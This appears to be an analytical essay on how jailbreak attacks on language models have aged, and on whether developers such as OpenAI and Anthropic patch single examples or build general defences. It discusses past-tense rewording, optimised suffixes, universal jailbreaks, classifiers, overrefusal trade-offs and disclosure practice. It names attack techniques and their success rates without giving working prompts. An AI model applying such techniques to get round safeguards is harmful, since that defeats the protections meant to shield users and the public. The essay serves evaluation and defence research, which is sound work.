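| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 0% | 61% |

The fine-tuned models resisted requests they had not been trained on, so the patch covered the transformation rule as well as the training examples. Both a frozen re-test and a regenerated one would have shown a large decline. The original model's figures come from all 100 requests rather than only the 50 test requests, but this difference cannot explain such a large drop. With 50 test requests, a measured ASR of 0% is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

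Raising the share of refusals from 2% to 5% stopped the remaining attacks but increased overrefusal from 6% to 22%. Larger shares increased overrefusal further with no clear gain in safety. The 2% mix was a reasonable compromise by the standards of the time. Llama-3 8B, with an instruction that encouraged refusals, had a similar ASR of 27% but refused 19% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

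The experiment does not show exactly what the models learned. The harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic, but the researchers do not say whether they were also in the past tense. A model that had learned to refuse nearly any question about how people used to do things could therefore have done well on this test. The researchers also report no future-tense attacks on the fine-tuned models, which would have shown whether the training carried over to a closely related transformation.

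"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" suggests why training models to refuse present-tense requests did not protect them against past-tense ones. It cites research showing that preference training in English carries over to other languages, and proposes that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but has to represent past and present differently. This remains a hypothesis, and GPT-4's answers to harmful requests in Zulu show that training does not always carry over between languages either.

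The experiment shows that a developer could patch the past-tense attack with little effort, but not that OpenAI did so. When Fang and colleagues re-tested GPT-4o in their 2026 study, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. OpenAI may have put its effort into successor models instead of GPT-4o.

### One attack fails and another still works

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared past-tense rewording with optimised suffixes, an attack that had been public for a year. Both had an ASR of 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo under the Llama-3 judge. On the newer GPT-4o, the ASR fell to 1% for the suffixes but rose to 65% for past-tense rewording. The requests and the judge were the same, so a general improvement in GPT-4o's refusals can't explain the result.

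Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that later models can patch known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. The dates support this conclusion, since Zou and colleagues published the suffix attack ten months before GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and the past-tense paper appeared two months after. However, a printed example of Crescendo, a multi-turn attack published in April 2024, had already ended with a question in the past tense.

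The suffixes may have failed even without a patch. They had been optimised for Vicuna, and text tuned to one model can lose its effect on less similar models. Optimising new suffixes for a closer relative of GPT-4o would have helped to separate the two explanations. R2D2 had certainly been trained against suffixes, and that training did not protect it from requests rephrased in the past tense.

### What OpenAI says it changed

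OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, describe two different kinds of improvement. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested the models without the product's other safeguards. It did slightly worse on the most severe biology requests, replying safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5.

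The product around the model changed more. OpenAI added classifiers that read patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause a reply while a second check decides whether the reply is harmful. An outsider who tested only the finished product could have seen an old attack succeed much less often and credited better refusal training, even though the model alone had barely improved.

The card also describes one patch. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class processors to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests without being rewritten for each one. The best one succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with the safeguards on, and on none after further changes. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak, so the drop to zero didn't happen because the jailbreak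 made the model less capable. But OpenAI reports the result only for that attack and not for variants, so we can't tell whether the patch also blocks similar attacks.

OpenAI says it put more work into the model itself for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the improvement to new robustness training and describes two tests that bear on whether this training generalises.

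The first test used a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this choice makes the older models look worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied none of Astra's training data, and Astra had high refusal rates across these tests. That is some evidence against simple memorisation, though two automated attackers may write similarly.

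The second test is more persuasive because it used attackers that adjusted their strategy over several turns and that OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against these attackers, without the product's other safeguards. But OpenAI both trained the model and chose the attackers, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

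OpenAI also re-tested old jailbreaks on Astra with all its safeguards in place, using methods that closely match frozen, regenerated and adaptive re-tests:

| What OpenAI tried on Astra | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks reported earlier | No qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development |
| Systematic variations of established attacks | No successful exploits on the benchmark |
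| Automated searches for new techniques | Further jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits |

OpenAI then patched the new jailbreaks. This is the pattern to expect when a developer has blocked known attacks and their close variants but new attacks remain possible. Unlike outsiders, the attackers in these searches could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Four private red-teaming companies with less access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

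Developers still face a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and overrefusing harmless ones. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

### Classifiers and quick fixes at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known defence, Constitutional Classifiers, is trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. It should therefore recognise harmful content in forms that nobody has listed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, says that human testers achieved only one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours of trying. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated attack that got past both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier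 for GPT-5.

Later classifiers show similar strengths and weaknesses. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the latest one blocked most of the collected jailbreaks but did not stop an automated search method. These results are consistent with a defence that generalises well across familiar attacks but can fail against one designed to defeat it.

*Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that some jailbreaks will succeed. When a new one appears, the developer automatically generates many similar prompts and uses them to improve the defence, for example by training a classifier on them. This is partway between patching an example and patching a rule. A re-test with regenerated prompts would probably show a lower success rate even if the developer had seen only a few real cases, but an unrelated attack could work as well as before.

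The companies' public comments are usually too general to identify a cause. After FAR.AI published its comparison of four developers' models in July 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the findings reflected sustained investment in safeguards. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that Google was constantly improving its safeguards and used several layers of protection. He cautioned against treating the results as a full assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity.

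### Attacks that take longer but still succeed

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time that the institute's experts needed to jailbreak different systems. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that extracted answers to biological misuse requests. The second took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The effort had increased by a factor of about

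(7 × 60) ÷ 10 = 42

but the attack succeeded both times. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, and says they produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The factor of 42 compares using an existing attack with inventing one. The ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the first attack, so the factor is a poor measure of how much harder invention has become. It does suggest that the public attacks the experts knew no longer worked on the second system, which is closer to what a re-test measures. The institute does not name the systems, so they may come from different developers, and the comparison may reflect differences between companies as well as progress over time.

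Progress has also been uneven across subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Most re-tests of published transformations use general sets of requests, such as AdvBench, which mostly fall outside the areas developers defend best. These re-tests could miss most of the improvement the institute describes. A test on biology alone would make such a model look far safer than it is for fraud or harassment.

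The institute credits the gains to deliberate work, naming Deliberative Alignment, Constitutional Classifiers, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. It found little sign that models become safer just by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The comparison covers models released by October 2025 and mixes developers with very different safety efforts. It is evidence against the idea that broader generalisation comes automatically with capability, but it is little help in judging whether better training methods can produce it.

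Later tests of OpenAI's models also found new jailbreaks. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks it received, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

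### Do developers patch examples or build general defences?

In 2023 and 2024, developers seem mostly to have patched attacks they already knew. GPT-3.5 came to refuse old role-play prompts but still answered new rewordings of them, and GPT-4o resisted suffix attacks but not requests reworded in the past tense. The newer gpt-oss-120b similarly resisted most old attacks but fell to a few recent ones. The institute expected GPT-5.6 to fall to attacks similar to those OpenAI had just fixed, which suggests that those fixes were narrow too.

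But FAR.AI also tried new combinations of public techniques, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Blocking individual prompts can't explain that result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding such a jailbreak would cost an attacker at least $14,000. Astra's results against unfamiliar attackers also suggest its training covered more than old prompts.

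Overall, the evidence suggests that patches have become broader but not fully general. The best-defended products now resist whole families of public techniques, at least for weapons and cyberattacks, but experts and automated searches still find new ways around the defenses. This also explains why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol while the UK institute found several. FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques without adapting them to the model's replies, whereas the institute's experts looked for new attacks.

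Even broad improvements may not last. Fable 5.1 appears easier to persuade than Fable 5, so developers have to repeat the tests on each new model. Davies expects attackers to keep improving and says developers are a long way from solving the problem against determined adversaries.

The best test of generality would use attacks invented after the model's training ended. If such an attack fails on the model alone but harmless requests in the same form get good answers, training on that attack can't explain the failure. Most re-tests instead run old attacks on newer models, so the developer could have trained on the published paper, its code or its prompts.

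### Disclosure and release notes

Some researchers tell developers about an attack before publishing it. Davies says that his team found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, reported them to the companies and helped to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute also presented its February 2026 announcement as part of a responsible disclosure process. In September 2025, the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had published a post, *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far software security's disclosure practices could work for AI safeguards.

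Academic papers do not follow one standard practice for disclosing jailbreaks to developers. In their paper, Andriushchenko and Flammarion thank OpenAI for research credits but do not mention telling any developer about the past-tense attack before publication. They released their code and the successful jailbreaks, which helped attackers and other researchers but also gave every developer ready-made training examples. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that the current disclosure system is failing while criminals and terrorist groups already use jailbreaks.

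Disclosure to the developer affects how to interpret a jailbreak's lifespan. If researchers notify a developer three months before publishing, the developer may patch the jailbreak before the paper appears, and an independent re-test on the day of publication could fail. Without the date of the notice, the jailbreak would look like one that never worked outside the original study.

Developers rarely state in their release notes which jailbreaks they have patched. Shen and colleagues inferred the November 2023 safeguard from its effects because OpenAI had not announced it. Recent system cards include much more about testing and report some fixes, such as the jailbreak that fell from 10% to 0%. But the jailbreak sections of the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards do not mention past-tense rewording, ASCII art or translation into low-resource languages, so readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI ever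 worked on these attacks. In software security, by contrast, public advisories usually list which versions have a flaw and which version fixes it.

### What outsiders can't infer

An outsider can't establish a developer's intent without the developer's records. Astra might refuse past-tense requests because OpenAI trained it on them, because training against other attacks happened to cover them, or because a monitor outside the model recognises the answer. The training data would show whether OpenAI had included the published prompts or variants of them. A log of which safeguard acted on each reply would distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by the product.

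The tester's account can also affect the result. OpenAI says it applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and that it may restrict or ban accounts. A researcher who sends thousands of harmful requests could plausibly be assessed as higher risk. The measured ASR would then be lower than the rate for a new user who tries the same attack once, even on the same model and the same day. Developers could help by telling approved testers which settings applied to their accounts.

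Records of changes would still not prove what caused a decline, because developers usually change many things between models. Proving the cause would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion came close to such a comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they did not test a version fine-tuned only on the ordinary conversations. Outsiders can make these comparisons with open-weight models or through a fine-tuning service, but only the developer of a closed model like Astra can make them for the training that produced it.
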